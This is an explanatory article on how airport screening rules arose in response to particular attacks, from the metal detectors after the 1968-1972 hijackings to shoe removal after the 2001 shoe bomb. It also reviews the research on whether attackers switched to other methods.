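# Airport screening rules made in answer to the last attack

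## What a checkpoint can detect and how its rules are changed

Airport passenger screening is the inspection of travellers and their belongings for weapons, explosives and other dangerous items before boarding. It takes place at a checkpoint, a line of machines and officers between the public part of the terminal and the departure gates. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a federal agency, runs the checkpoints. Other countries have their own authorities but use broadly similar machines.

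Much of what passengers do at a checkpoint goes back to one attack or plot. They walk through metal detectors because of the hijackings of around 1970, and they pack small bottles of shampoo because of a plot that British police broke up in 2006. The question of whether a defence built this way can hold against opponents who study it also arises outside airports. AI companies, for example, often learn of a way round a model's safeguards when someone uses it, and then close that one gap. For airports, the answer depends a good deal on what the machines physically respond to and how fast the people in charge can change the procedure around them.

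### One passenger, one bag

At American checkpoints in the late 2000s, passengers walked through a metal detector while their carry-on bags went through an X-ray machine. *Aviation Security* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls this primary screening. Most passengers had no further screening. Secondary screening (a hand-held metal detector, a pat-down, a bag search, a swab for explosives) began only when the metal detector sounded, an officer noticed something on the X-ray image, or a computer system or random draw had selected the passenger. As a result, the swab, the only test specifically for explosives, was used mostly on people who had already drawn attention in some other way.

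The metal detector is the oldest of these devices and the simplest. Paulter (2001), in *Users' Guide for Hand-Held and Walk-Through Metal Detectors*, explains the principle for police and prison staff. One coil generates a changing magnetic field and a second coil senses it. When something that conducts electricity comes between them, the field sets small loops of current running inside it, called eddy currents. These produce a magnetic field of their own, which the second coil registers as a disturbance. Steel and other materials that magnetize distort the field too. (The name is slightly wrong, then: as Paulter notes, conductive plastics and salt water also register, and so does human tissue.)

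Most explosives are organic compounds that neither conduct electricity nor magnetize, so a metal detector's field passes through them without producing a signal. Turning up the sensitivity does not help, because there is no signal to amplify, and it leads to more needless searches. Prisons want to find objects as small as a paper clip, but a courthouse looks for guns and for knives with blades over three inches, so its detectors have to ignore smaller objects or the staff will spend the day on needless searches. Airports face the courthouse's problem with far longer queues.

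The X-ray machine measures how much a beam weakens as it crosses the bag, and denser material weakens it more. Most machines now use beams at more than one energy, which lets the software sort materials into rough classes and show each class in its own colour. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) describes the main limit of the common two-dimensional machine, which is that the beam comes from one direction, so objects along its path overlap in the picture. In a tightly packed bag, one object can hide another, which is why passengers take laptops out.

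A person then has to read the picture. Cani and colleagues list monotony, fatigue, stress, poor training and error among the problems at this stage. They add that real threats are very rare, which makes the task hard for software as well as for people. A coloured shape also does not identify a chemical, so TSA uses a separate bottle scanner to distinguish liquid explosives from harmless liquids. According to a fact sheet that TSA last updated in May 2021, officers use it mainly on medical liquids in containers larger than the usual limit.

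Trace detection comes closest to testing for explosives directly. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2007), an earlier audit of how TSA changes its procedures, describes how an officer rubs a swab along the inside and outside of a suspicious object and puts it into a machine that analyses it chemically for residues. Officers also swab passengers' hands. The method does not measure shape or quantity, and it works only if some residue has reached the surface the officer rubs, so a clean swab is weak evidence that a bag is safe. Swabbing is also slow. In 2005 TSA tried out a machine that looked for traces on boarding passes and identity cards, but decided against wider use, partly because staff had to do so much of the sampling by hand. Its next attempt, a walk-through portal that blew puffs of air at the passenger, failed in service.

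Body scanners can detect non-metallic objects that metal detectors miss. The type now used in American airports sends out millimetre waves, which are radio waves of very short wavelength. The National Academies' *Airport Passenger Screening Using Millimeter Wave Machines* (2017), a safety review that TSA requested, explains that the waves pass through clothing, bounce off the skin and anything lying against it, and return to an array of antennas. Software then marks the location of anything that looks out of place on a generic outline of a person, front and back. Because the waves bounce off many materials, the scanner can detect a ceramic blade or a packet of powder as well as a gun. It shows the officer where an object is but not what it is or what it is made of, so the officer has to find out with a pat-down. By May 2021, TSA had nearly 950 of these machines at about 340 airports.

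The corresponding advance for bags is the computed tomography (CT) scanner, similar to those used in hospitals. An X-ray camera spins around the belt and takes hundreds of images, which a computer combines into a three-dimensional model that the officer can inspect from different sides. This largely removes the problem of overlapping objects, and passengers can leave their laptops in their bags. The software also estimates the density of each item. In a notice about a new machine at Norfolk, Virginia, TSA (2020) said that the system could automatically detect explosives, including liquid ones, but the detection rates that would test this claim are secret. Ordinary goods can fall in the same density range as an explosive, so an alarm still leads to a search. CT machines are also expensive and slower than flat X-ray, which Cani and colleagues give as the reason that most X-ray screening equipment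 in use was still two-dimensional in 2025.

### Who can change the procedure

Congress created TSA through the Aviation and Transportation Security Act in November 2001, two months after hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September. The act made the agency responsible for securing civil aviation, including screening every passenger and bag. A year later another law moved TSA from the Department of Transportation into the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In December 2004 Congress told DHS to give high priority to checkpoint equipment that detects non-metallic weapons and explosives, so the metal detector's inability to detect them was known by then.

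TSA can make some changes without outside agreement because it writes the manual of standard operating procedures that officers follow. It had issued 25 versions by the time GAO reported in April 2007. In the nine months of 2005 that GAO examined closely, TSA considered 92 changes to the way officers screened people and bags, and adopted 48. The changes that travellers remember are a small and unusual part of the total. Only 14 of the 92 proposals started from a threat to aviation, while 36 came from the daily experience of airport staff and 29 from passengers' complaints.

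TSA can change its screening rules quickly. It revised its treatment of liquids four times between August and November 2006. But GAO found that when TSA tried out seven new procedures at selected airports in 2005 and early 2006, it generally did not collect the data that would have shown whether the procedures caught more explosives or freed officers to look for them. Officials agreed that such evaluation was important, but said the pressure to put measures in place fast was one of the difficulties.

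TSA follows a more formal process to change what airlines and airports must do. Each operates under a security programme that TSA has approved. To amend an airport's programme on its own initiative, TSA must ordinarily give the operator notice and a chance to comment, as the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, explained in a case that arose from concerns about airport workers. TSA's internal policy sets out the same rule for security programmes in general, but exempts emergency amendments.

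Under that exception, which is the fast route, TSA can respond to an immediate threat by issuing a security directive to American airlines and airports, or an emergency amendment to foreign airlines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an airline that receives a directive may submit comments, but these do not delay the directive's effective date. The airline may show the text only to people with an operational need to know it, so passengers may never be able to read a rule they must follow at the checkpoint.

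TSA can issue security directives very quickly. The Federal Register's *Ratification of Security Directives and Emergency Amendment* (2021) records that TSA ordered masks at airports and on aircraft on 31 January 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, effective the next day. Other directives take longer. GAO's *International Aviation Security* (2019) found that TSA might need a few weeks to extend an existing directive to new places, and several months to issue a broad one.

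The legal checks on these powers are light. A directive issued under the emergency power in TSA's founding statute can last beyond 90 days only if an oversight board ratifies it. Emergency amendments under TSA's own aviation regulations do not need ratification, according to DHS's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation*. Two railway companies challenged TSA's use of the statutory power in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. TSA*, arguing that a standing danger of cyberattack is not an emergency and that TSA should have invited comment before imposing its cybersecurity rules. In 2025 the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, disagreed. The case concerned trains, but its reasoning suggests that TSA can skip consultation even when a threat is not new or sudden.

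Temporary rules can stay in force for years. TSA's policy is that directives should eventually lapse or move into the regular programmes. In March 2019 GAO counted 46 in force for flights from foreign airports to the United States. TSA had issued 25 of them before 2014, and several were more than ten years old. On average it had renewed or updated each one five times.

Those 46 directives show how far the agency's authority extends. About 300 foreign airports have direct flights to the United States, and TSA cannot give orders to any of them, but it can set conditions for the airlines. Every carrier that flies to the country, American or foreign, must keep a security programme acceptable to TSA, which inspects carriers for compliance. If TSA thinks an airport's fence is inadequate, it can require the airlines there to post guards around their parked aircraft or to screen passengers again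 at the gate.

The European Union (EU) sets aviation security rules through common legislation. Its first regulation on the subject dates from December 2002. The EU adopted it as a result of the 11 September attacks, according to the recitals of the law that replaced it, in the British text from the Civil Aviation Authority (2021). The replacement, the EU's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), is still the framework, last consolidated on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Legislation* page lists the regulations that supplement it. According to the European Parliament's *Air Transport* fact sheet, member states may apply stricter measures than the common standard, so a government facing a threat of its own can act without waiting for the others.

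Britain kept a version of the EU regulation after leaving the Union. The transport secretary has overall responsibility, and the Civil Aviation Authority drafts the detailed requirements. The staff who draft them moved to the Authority from the Department for Transport in April 2014, according to the Authority's *Aviation Security* (2024). The industry must also obey directions issued under the Aviation Security Act 1982 (Department for Transport, 2011). These directions are the nearest British equivalent of a TSA security directive.

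### Attackers who adapt

A *reactive rule* is a security measure that an authority adopts in response to one attack or plot and aims at the method used in it. In August 2004, explosions destroyed two Russian airliners in flight, and women were suspected of hiding the explosives under their clothing. TSA responded in September with a more invasive pat-down. By December, after passengers complained and it reviewed the threat information again, TSA had softened the procedure. This was an early case of *rollback*, the relaxation or repeal of a security rule.

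Attackers can respond to such rules. An *adaptive adversary* learns what the defence checks for and chooses a method accordingly. McGuire (1989), in *Explosive Detection Producing Explosive Controversy*, described this pattern. Hijackers used pistols in the 1960s, and attackers later turned to dynamite. Most detectors could find dynamite, and the more sophisticated groups then turned to military explosives, which required better detectors. McGuire, who edited a counter-terrorism newsletter, saw no reason to think the cycle had ended. This brief account does not prove that detectors caused each shift, but security agencies have come to expect attackers to adapt. According to GAO, TSA warned in an August 2005 threat assessment that terrorists would probably look for new ways past the checkpoint.

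*Substitution* is switching to another method, target or place after the first has become harder. A thief who finds a heavy lock on one bicycle and steals the next one instead has made a substitution. The lock may still have been worthwhile, since the second bicycle may be worth less. A *patch* fixes one known weakness and leaves the rest of the system as it was. Putting every passenger's shoes through the X-ray machine is a patch, because it changes how shoes are screened and leaves the search of everything else the same.

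The first attacks were a wave of hijackings from 1968 to 1972. In December 2001 a passenger tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami. In August 2006 British police arrested a group that planned to destroy transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, and on Christmas Day 2009 a passenger tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear on a flight to Detroit. Bombs inside printer cartridges travelled as air cargo in October 2010. Intelligence about explosives in laptops emerged in 2017, as did a plot to bomb a flight from Australia with parts sent by air cargo from Turkey. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at cargo sites in Europe.

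## Metal detectors after the hijackings of 1968 to 1972

On 1 May 1961 a hijacker diverted a National Airlines flight from Miami to Cuba, the first hijacking of an American airliner. Seven more followed by the end of 1967, and then 124 between 1968 and 1972. These counts, which include failed attempts, come from Landes's 1978 paper *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*. Most of the hijackers wanted transport, and in 1969, 96 per cent of them were trying to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution at home. They usually got there, partly because American policy was not to resist them physically (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*).

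### From a discreet profile to a search of everyone

Hijackers took eight airliners to Cuba in January 1969 alone. The next month the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw airport security before TSA existed, set up a task force. According to *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013), the airlines had enough influence in Washington to block any measure that would inconvenience their customers, so the task force needed something that most travellers would not notice. John Dailey, an FAA psychologist on the task force, reviewed all of the more than seventy American hijackings since 1961 and recorded how the hijackers dressed, where they lived and when they travelled.

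The result was a behavioural profile of about a dozen characteristics. *Task force deterrence of air piracy* (Reighard and Dailey, 1978) describes a screening system that combined this profile with a metal detector, then usually called a magnetometer. Eastern Air Lines, which depended on its Florida routes, was using both at some of its terminals by October 1969, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Perfecting the People Filter*. The system was voluntary and left most passengers alone.

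In September 1970 President Nixon ordered airlines to deploy surveillance equipment at "all appropriate airports", as quoted by the National Academies. The government also put armed marshals on selected flights, with about 1,200 marshals at the peak. It did not require airlines to screen passengers until 31 January 1972, when the FAA gave them less than a week to adopt a screening system. Even then, airlines could choose among the profile, a metal detector, an identity check and a physical search.

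The FAA had proposed this rule the previous September, and some commenters objected to its cost. When the FAA published the rest of the package in March 1972, it replied that ten years of meetings with the industry had been enough. It also cut airlines' deadline for submitting written security programmes from 90 days to 60 because of the recent hijackings for ransom. The package let the FAA amend an airline's programme with immediate effect in an emergency, much as TSA can now through its fast route.

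The rule changed little for most travellers. Koerner writes in *The Year of the Skyjacker* that in 1972 a passenger could still walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, and few went through a metal detector. In August the FAA told airlines not to board anyone who fitted the profile until staff had searched them. In November three men with guns and hand grenades seized Southern Airways Flight 49 and threatened to crash it into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, unless they received $10 million. The airline delivered part of the money, but the men kept the passengers and flew to Cuba, where the authorities arrested the hijackers, according to CFR Education, the teaching arm of the Council on Foreign Relations.

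In December 1972 the FAA issued an emergency rule requiring airlines to scan every passenger and inspect every carry-on bag. In its history of aviation security, TSA traces the rule to the Southern Airways hijacking, another violent hijacking in October and a bomb found in March aboard an airliner that had just left New York. The rule took effect on 5 January 1973, less than two months after the Southern Airways hijacking. Some of Eastern's terminals had already had metal detectors for more than three years, and the delay had been over whether to use them on every passenger.

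The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, yet Kaufer (1974) noted in *The Security Fixation*, a comment in Harvard's student newspaper, that the order to search every traveller, suspected or not, had caused no controversy after 21 months. Kaufer suggested that Watergate had given people more dramatic constitutional issues to worry about. Congress endorsed universal screening in the Air Transportation Security Act in August 1974, and it has never been rolled back.

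### What else changed around 1973

Hijackings of American carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, according to *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), an article for TSA's twenty-fifth anniversary. Other counts differ because writers disagree about what to include. Landes counts one hijacking in 1973, and Kaufer counts 35 attempts in 1972. All show a steep drop within a few months of the new rule, but by then several other developments would also have discouraged hijackers.

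Cuba had become less attractive to hijackers. The Cuban government made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and some hijackers who came home voluntarily told Americans how Cuba had treated them. The share of hijackers heading there dropped from 96 per cent in 1969 to 73 per cent in 1970, 64 per cent in 1971 and 25 per cent in 1972. In February 1973 the two countries agreed that each would return hijackers or put them on trial. Universal screening had begun a month earlier, so it is hard to measure the effect of either one separately.

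Hijacking for money had stopped paying too. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000, and nobody has found him since. Seventeen others tried the same thing and, according to Landes, all failed. Three died, and the authorities captured the other fourteen, eleven of whom went to prison for an average of 43 years. A modification to the rear doors of the two aircraft types the parachutists favoured then made the jump much more dangerous.

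The share of hijackers caught within a year of the crime rose from 15 per cent in 1968 to 60 per cent in 1972. Courts were also imposing long sentences, averaging almost 30 years for those sentenced from 1972 to 1974. From February 1973 the FAA required a local police officer at every checkpoint while passengers were boarding.

The wave might also have ended by itself. In a 1986 study summarised by Dugan and colleagues, Holden estimated that each successful ransom hijacking in the United States led to about two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed hijackings had no such effect. If that is right, a run of failures could end a wave quickly, and Cooper's imitators had such a run before January 1973. But it would also make screening more effective, since preventing one successful hijacking would also prevent the attempts it would have inspired.

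### How many hijackings screening prevented

Landes tried to separate these causes with regressions, which estimate how closely one quantity follows several others at once. He related the number of American hijackings in each quarter from 1961 to 1976 to the chance of capture, the chance of prison once captured, and the length of the sentence. He also allowed for factors such as the number of flights and the unemployment rate. About half the quarters had no hijackings, so he had to estimate the risk of capture for those quarters. As a check, he repeated the analysis using the number of days, and the number of flights, between hijackings. Each time, hijackings were rarer when the risk of capture was higher.

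To estimate the effect of screening, he fitted the equations only to the years before it began and projected them forward to the third quarter of 1976. Assuming no screening and a risk of capture that stayed at its 1972 level, he projected 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place (his summary gives the upper figure as 67). He attributed somewhat more than half of the reduction to deterrence at the checkpoint and the rest to the higher risk of capture once a hijacking had begun. Screening contributed to that higher risk too, because a crew could now suspect that a man who said he had a bomb was bluffing.

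Landes also tested the idea that hijacking was a fad by adding hijackings outside the United States to his equations, since they should follow the same fad. The effect of capture remained. He estimated that halving the number of foreign hijackings from 1968 to 1972 would have been associated with 19 to 23 fewer American ones, whereas catching 80 per cent of hijackers in those years, instead of 45 per cent, would have prevented 68 to 78. He also found that American arrests and sentences did not predict hijackings abroad, which they should have done if the pattern were a coincidence of timing.

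The forecast still relies mainly on five unusual years, because 124 of the 132 hijackings before screening began took place from 1968 to 1972, and no regression can establish with certainty what would have followed. The forecast also does not separate the effect of screening from the effects of other changes in early 1973. But even if the true number were half of his lowest estimate, screening and the measures that came with it would have prevented about 20 hijackings in under four years, nearly twice as many as occurred.

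Landes put the net cost of screening at $194 million over the period, in 1974 dollars, or about 26 cents per passenger. That works out at $3.2 million to $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented, depending on how much credit goes to the agreement with Cuba. For the spending to break even, the harm to the average hijacked passenger would have to be equivalent to a loss of $77,000 to $219,000. He had no figures for the time passengers spent in queues, so the full cost was higher.

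According to a congressional report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Airport Security Lacking*, the screening programme had detected more than 30,000 firearms and led to nearly 13,000 arrests by 1985, and might have averted more than 100 hijackings. The gun count is weak evidence for the hijacking figure, because it does not show how many of the owners meant to hijack a plane. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation whom Rahmanan interviewed, accepts that deterrence is hard to measure but thinks that even the primitive security of the 1970s put attackers off.

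Metal detectors did not end hijacking in the United States. Dugan and colleagues' database lists 20 attempts on flights from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, about half the 1969 peak of 39. The airline contractors who ran the checkpoints until the TSA took over also missed some of the imitation weapons and explosives that FAA inspectors regularly carried through. McGuire reports that screeners detected 78.9 per cent of these test objects in 1987. The rate rose to 91.9 per cent in the first half of 1989, after the FAA began to fine airlines more heavily.

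### Whether attackers switched to other methods

Landes counted only hijackings, so he could not tell whether people who gave up on hijacking did something else instead. Enders and Sandler (1993) investigated this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on transnational terrorism, meaning politically motivated attacks that involve more than one country. The data came from ITERATE, a collection researchers compile from news reports around the world.

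The method combines a vector autoregression with an intervention analysis. The vector autoregression is a set of equations, one for each type of attack, that relate the number of attacks of that type in a quarter to the recent numbers of every type. These equations account for the usual variation in attacks, including any tendency for kidnappings to rise as hijackings fall. The intervention analysis adds a variable that is zero before a policy begins and one afterwards. If kidnappings after early 1973 are higher than the equations would otherwise predict, the variable's coefficient measures the difference, and the researcher interprets it as the effect of the metal detectors.

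Enders and Sandler found that hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors. Kidnappings, assassinations and barricade hostage-takings, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, increased. According to *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Bocchino's account of the work from Enders's university, the increases offset the decreases roughly one for one, which would mean the detectors changed the kind of attack but not the total number.

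The raw totals are at least consistent with that. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) gives US State Department figures that average 377 transnational attacks a year for 1970 to 1972 and 374 for 1973 to 1975. Deaths more than doubled between the two periods, from 314 to 698. But the yearly attack totals vary widely (264 in 1971, 558 in 1972), mostly for reasons unrelated to airports.

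A more basic difficulty is that the two sets of attackers hardly overlap. The Americans whom screening deterred mostly wanted to get to Cuba or collect a ransom, and someone like that who cannot smuggle a pistol onto a plane is unlikely to assassinate an ambassador instead. Substituting another kind of attack makes sense for organised groups with a political aim and a choice of methods, but these groups seldom hijacked aircraft from American airports. Dugan and colleagues found only five such cases up to 1985.

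That makes their study especially useful, because it separates hijackers by motive. They collected 1,101 attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003, mainly from FAA records, and used the 826 best-documented ones, from 1947 to 1985, for the statistics. They counted a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands. They used a hazard model to estimate how likely a new attempt was on any day, given the time since the last one, and how that likelihood changed after each policy.

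The researchers' "metal detectors" variable, which starts in February 1973, covers the detectors, the agreement with Cuba and the police officers at checkpoints. These measures all came within about a month of each other, so the researchers could not separate their effects. The results below are converted from the published coefficients into percentages.

| Group of hijackings | Attempts | Change in the rate of new attempts after February 1973 | Statistically significant |
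|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | 61% lower | Yes |
| From US airports | 265 | 80% lower | Yes |
| From other airports | 556 | 48% lower | Yes |
| Not terrorist | 700 | 63% lower | Yes |
| Terrorist | 123 | 47% lower | No |

Dugan and colleagues' estimates are too uncertain to support their conclusion that the policies had no impact on terrorist hijackings. The estimate for terrorists is a fall of nearly half, which narrowly misses statistical significance. With 123 cases, the range of uncertainty runs from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of 17 per cent. They also acknowledge that the difference between terrorists and other hijackers is weak evidence for their hypothesis.

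Geography could also explain much of the gap. The FAA's rule applied at American airports, but nearly all the terrorist hijackings began in other countries, which installed detectors later and at different times. The estimate for terrorist hijackings (47 per cent) is almost the same as the estimate for all hijackings from foreign airports (48 per cent). Terrorists may have been no harder to deter than other hijackers, and most of them may have boarded at airports that did not yet have metal detectors.

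Dugan and colleagues found that the FAA's looser rule of January 1972, which let airlines choose their own screening method, did not reduce hijackings from American airports. They suggest that potential hijackers noticed the metal detectors because they were visible and public, whereas the earlier rule was neither. They also found that the chance that a hijacking from an American airport would succeed fell from 30 per cent to 5 per cent after February 1973.

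The most frequently cited summary of the evidence is *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (2006), a systematic review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that assesses research on social policy. They went through more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found seven that evaluated a policy with at least moderate rigour, five of which covered airport screening. On average, screening was associated with 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, usually a quarter. The net change was about one attack fewer, with a margin of error from 2.9 fewer to one more, so it could easily have been zero.

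Except for Landes, the five studies are closer to one study done four times than to independent confirmation. Enders, Sandler or their colleague Cauley worked on each of those four, and all four relied mainly on the same chronologies of terrorism. Lum and colleagues warn that the findings are not independent and that the averages are for illustration only. The totals also count the kidnapping of one person the same as the hijacking of a full airliner, so replacing one hijacking with one other attack could be worse or quite a bit better, depending on who gets hurt.

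Based on the review, CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates airport screening as promising for reducing hijackings. It also notes that other attacks may have increased and that data from so long ago may not apply to current measures.

Later researchers have mostly found less substitution. Hsu's doctoral thesis, *Unstoppable?* (2011), used a different dataset, the Global Terrorism Database, to test whether three security measures had led attackers to change their weapons, targets or types of attack. In most cases they had not. Criminologists had expected this, since studies of ordinary crime often find that offenders give up when they meet an obstacle. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) examined the security measures that followed the attacks of September 2001 and found no sign that they had pushed attacks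 onto American targets abroad.

Enders and Sandler expected attacks to move from rich countries to poor ones after 2001, but *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography* (2005) found no clear general shift. It did find that attacks, especially those on American targets, had moved from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia. There are also individual cases of attackers switching targets. A summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites an al-Qaeda cell in Turkey that gave up on the well-defended American embassy in 2003 and attacked a British consulate instead.

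The evidence that hijackings fell is much stronger than the evidence that other attacks rose. Researchers using different data and methods all find the fall, which was largest where the rule applied. The claim that attackers fully replaced hijackings with other attacks rests on one group of researchers, one main source of data and a variable that would also capture any other change in terrorism around 1973. Organised groups probably switched to other attacks to some extent, but full replacement remains unproven.

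### Bombs in checked baggage

Attackers bombed airliners long before anyone screened passengers, which does not quite fit the usual account that they turned to bombs because metal detectors stopped the hijackers. In November 1955, Jack Graham put a bomb in his mother's luggage to collect on her life insurance and killed all 44 people on a flight that had just left Denver. After a bomber destroyed another airliner in January 1960, killing 34, there were public demands for machines to inspect baggage, according to TSA. These bombings had made the danger well known by the time the FAA wrote its rules.

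The rules of 1972 and 1973 focused on the cabin. The 1972 regulation required airlines to have security procedures for checked bags but let the airlines decide what those procedures were. The universal search of 1973 covered passengers and what they carried on board, so checked bags did not pass through the checkpoint. This made sense against hijackers, who need their weapons with them, but it did not protect against a bomber who did not plan to be on the plane.

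On 23 June 1985 a bomb in a checked suitcase destroyed Air India Flight 182 off the coast of Ireland, killing all 329 people aboard. The passenger who had checked in the suitcase at Vancouver never boarded. The congressional report on screening published that autumn called for more research into detecting explosives. On 21 December 1988 a bomb hidden in a radio cassette player blew up Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing all 259 people aboard and 11 on the ground.

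After Lockerbie, American airlines at European and Middle Eastern airports had to X-ray or search every checked bag and match it to a passenger. To match bags, staff confirm that each bag's owner is on the aircraft and remove the bag if the owner is not. Matching needs no technology beyond good records, and it closes the gap that the Air India bomber used.

Matching bags to passengers assumes that nobody will travel with a bomb in their own luggage, which fails if the passenger is willing to die or has been deceived. In 1955 Graham's mother was on the plane with his bomb in her suitcase. In April 1986 Nizar Hindawi tried to send his pregnant girlfriend from London to Israel with a bomb in her suitcase, apparently without her knowledge. Matching would not have stopped her, because she would have boarded the same plane as her bag. Security staff from El Al, the Israeli airline, found the bomb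 by searching the bag, which is why the rule after Lockerbie required inspection as well as matching.

Inspecting every bag was much harder. The FAA wanted airlines to install thermal neutron analysis machines, which bombard a suitcase with neutrons and detect the gamma rays that nitrogen gives off. Most explosives of the time were rich in nitrogen, but wool and leather also contain a lot of it. Each machine weighed ten tons, cost about $1 million and took roughly six seconds per bag. Security staff at TWA thought the airline might need as many as 35 at New York's Kennedy airport alone. At least three countries refused to have the machines at their airports because they contained radioactive material.

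McGuire found that the FAA had announced this plan five weeks before the Lockerbie bombing, with almost the same schedule as the version the transportation secretary presented in April 1989. The secretary presented it as a response to the bombing, and the public took it for one. A measure can therefore look reactive when the attack only provided political support for something already planned. The metal detectors of 1973 had a similar history.

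Even with that support, general inspection of checked bags in the United States took many more years. In April 2002 TSA announced that it would deploy up to 1,100 explosive detection systems and 4,700 trace detection machines at 429 airports to screen all bags by the end of that year. The attacks of 11 September 2001, in which the hijackers used no bombs, finally prompted this deadline, which fell 14 years after the Lockerbie bombing.

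## Shoe removal after the shoe bomb of 2001

On 22 December 2001, while TSA was still working out how to inspect every checked bag, Richard Reid boarded American Airlines Flight 63 from Paris to Miami with a bomb in his shoes and tried to set it off over the Atlantic. Reid was a 28-year-old British citizen who had trained with al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Because of him, Americans took their shoes off at airports for almost two decades, although TSA did not make this a general rule until nearly five years after the attack attempt. When the government dropped the rule in 2025, its own inspector general warned that some of the machines could not screen passengers properly with their shoes on.

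### Reid's attempt and a second bomber

Reid had first tried to fly a day earlier. Staff at Charles de Gaulle airport became suspicious because he had paid cash for his ticket and had no bags to check in, and French police questioned him for so long that he missed the flight. They let him go, and he boarded the next day without anyone having examined his shoes.

The metal detectors did not catch the bomb either, because the explosive was not metallic. Jeffrey Price, an aviation professor, told Fox News that metal detectors at the time also had trouble detecting anything near the floor. An X-ray might have shown the alterations to Reid's shoes, but he kept them on.

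During the flight, Hermis Moutardier, a flight attendant, smelled smoke and found Reid with a lit match. She told him to put it out. When she came back, he was bent over one of his shoes, trying to light a fuse. He pushed her away when she reached for it, and he bit Cristina Jones, a colleague who came to help. Passengers held him down and tied him up with belts and headphone cords, and a doctor on board sedated him. The pilots diverted to Boston. Reid pleaded guilty in October 2002, and a federal judge sentenced him to life in prison in January 2003.

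This fits the view of Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who coined the term "security theater". He told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since September 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they have to fight back. But a cockpit door is no help against a bomb, and the passengers on Flight 63 could act only because the fuse didn't catch at the first attempt and Reid fumbled in plain view for some time.

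A second man, Saajid Badat from Gloucester in England, had a matching bomb. He had trained with Reid and agreed to blow up a different flight to the United States. That December he told his handlers he was pulling out, and he kept the dismantled device at home. British police found it when they arrested him in November 2003. He pleaded guilty in 2005, received a 13-year sentence and later gave evidence against other al-Qaeda members.

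Badat's device strengthens the case for the rule, because an organisation that has made the same bomb twice may well make it again. A single strange attack by one man would be a poor reason to change the routine of hundreds of millions of travellers. However, checkpoints played no part in Badat's failure to attack.

### Spot checks, then a general rule

Screeners at American airports soon began checking some passengers' shoes. For the next few years TSA encouraged people to take off their shoes, especially those with thick soles, and anyone who refused risked a closer search. Taking shoes off also prevented some needless alarms at the metal detector, since many shoes contain metal supports.

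In August 2006, the same month British police broke up the plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives, TSA made shoe removal compulsory for nearly everyone, citing intelligence about a continuing threat. News reports often compress this history. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*, for example, describes the rule as starting in 2006 after Reid's attempt, as if one had led directly to the other. The FAA, by contrast, had imposed universal screening less than two months after the Southern Airways hijacking.

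Price told Fox News that passengers had to take off their shoes if the equipment could not show what was inside them. This is a good explanation of why TSA chose the measure, but not of why it waited until 2006, since metal detectors could not detect explosives in 2001 either. TSA more likely acted then because the liquids plot had revived the fear of a bomb in the cabin, and passengers would put up with almost anything.

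The general American rule on removing shoes did not exist when al-Qaeda's followers planned the liquids attack, so it cannot have been why they turned from shoes to liquids. At most, the earlier spot checks and the publicity around Reid had made shoes less attractive. Interest in shoe bombs persisted, and in February 2014 the US government warned airlines flying to the United States that terrorists might again try to hide explosives in footwear.

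Passengers took off their shoes and sent them through the X-ray machine with their bags. An officer could then check the image for soles that had an odd shape or density or contained parts that did not belong there, though the usual limits of X-ray screening still applied.

The shoe-removal rule, the most visible American response to the shoe bomb, applied mainly to people boarding in the United States. It would not have applied to Reid, who boarded in Paris, or to Badat, who was supposed to board in Europe. TSA could have regulated screening for flights like theirs only by setting conditions for the airlines.

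### Exemptions and shoe scanners

TSA began to loosen the rule in 2011, when it let children aged 12 and under keep their shoes on. The next year it extended this to people aged 75 and over. It also launched PreCheck, which offers lighter screening to travellers who undergo a background check. By July 2025, membership cost around $80 for five years, and members could keep on their shoes, belts and light jackets (Chapman, 2025, *After nearly 20 years of shoeless tyranny, TSA takes steps to change*).

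Each exemption is easy to defend, since small children and people in their late seventies rarely attack airliners and the government has at least reviewed the records of PreCheck members. But the exemptions also changed the basis of the rule. In 2006 TSA treated every shoe as a possible bomb, whereas from 2011 it estimated the risk that each group of travellers posed and accepted some of it. The repeal in 2025 extended that acceptance to all travellers.

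A machine that could inspect shoes while people wore them would have made the choice unnecessary. In 2007 a company running fast lanes for registered travellers installed such a scanner at Orlando airport. TSA decided the scanner did not detect explosives well enough to let people keep their shoes on. The agency tested other machines over the following years but adopted none for general use. Later the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built a scanner that images shoes with millimetre waves while the traveller stands on a low platform. The company Liberty Defense licensed it in 2021.

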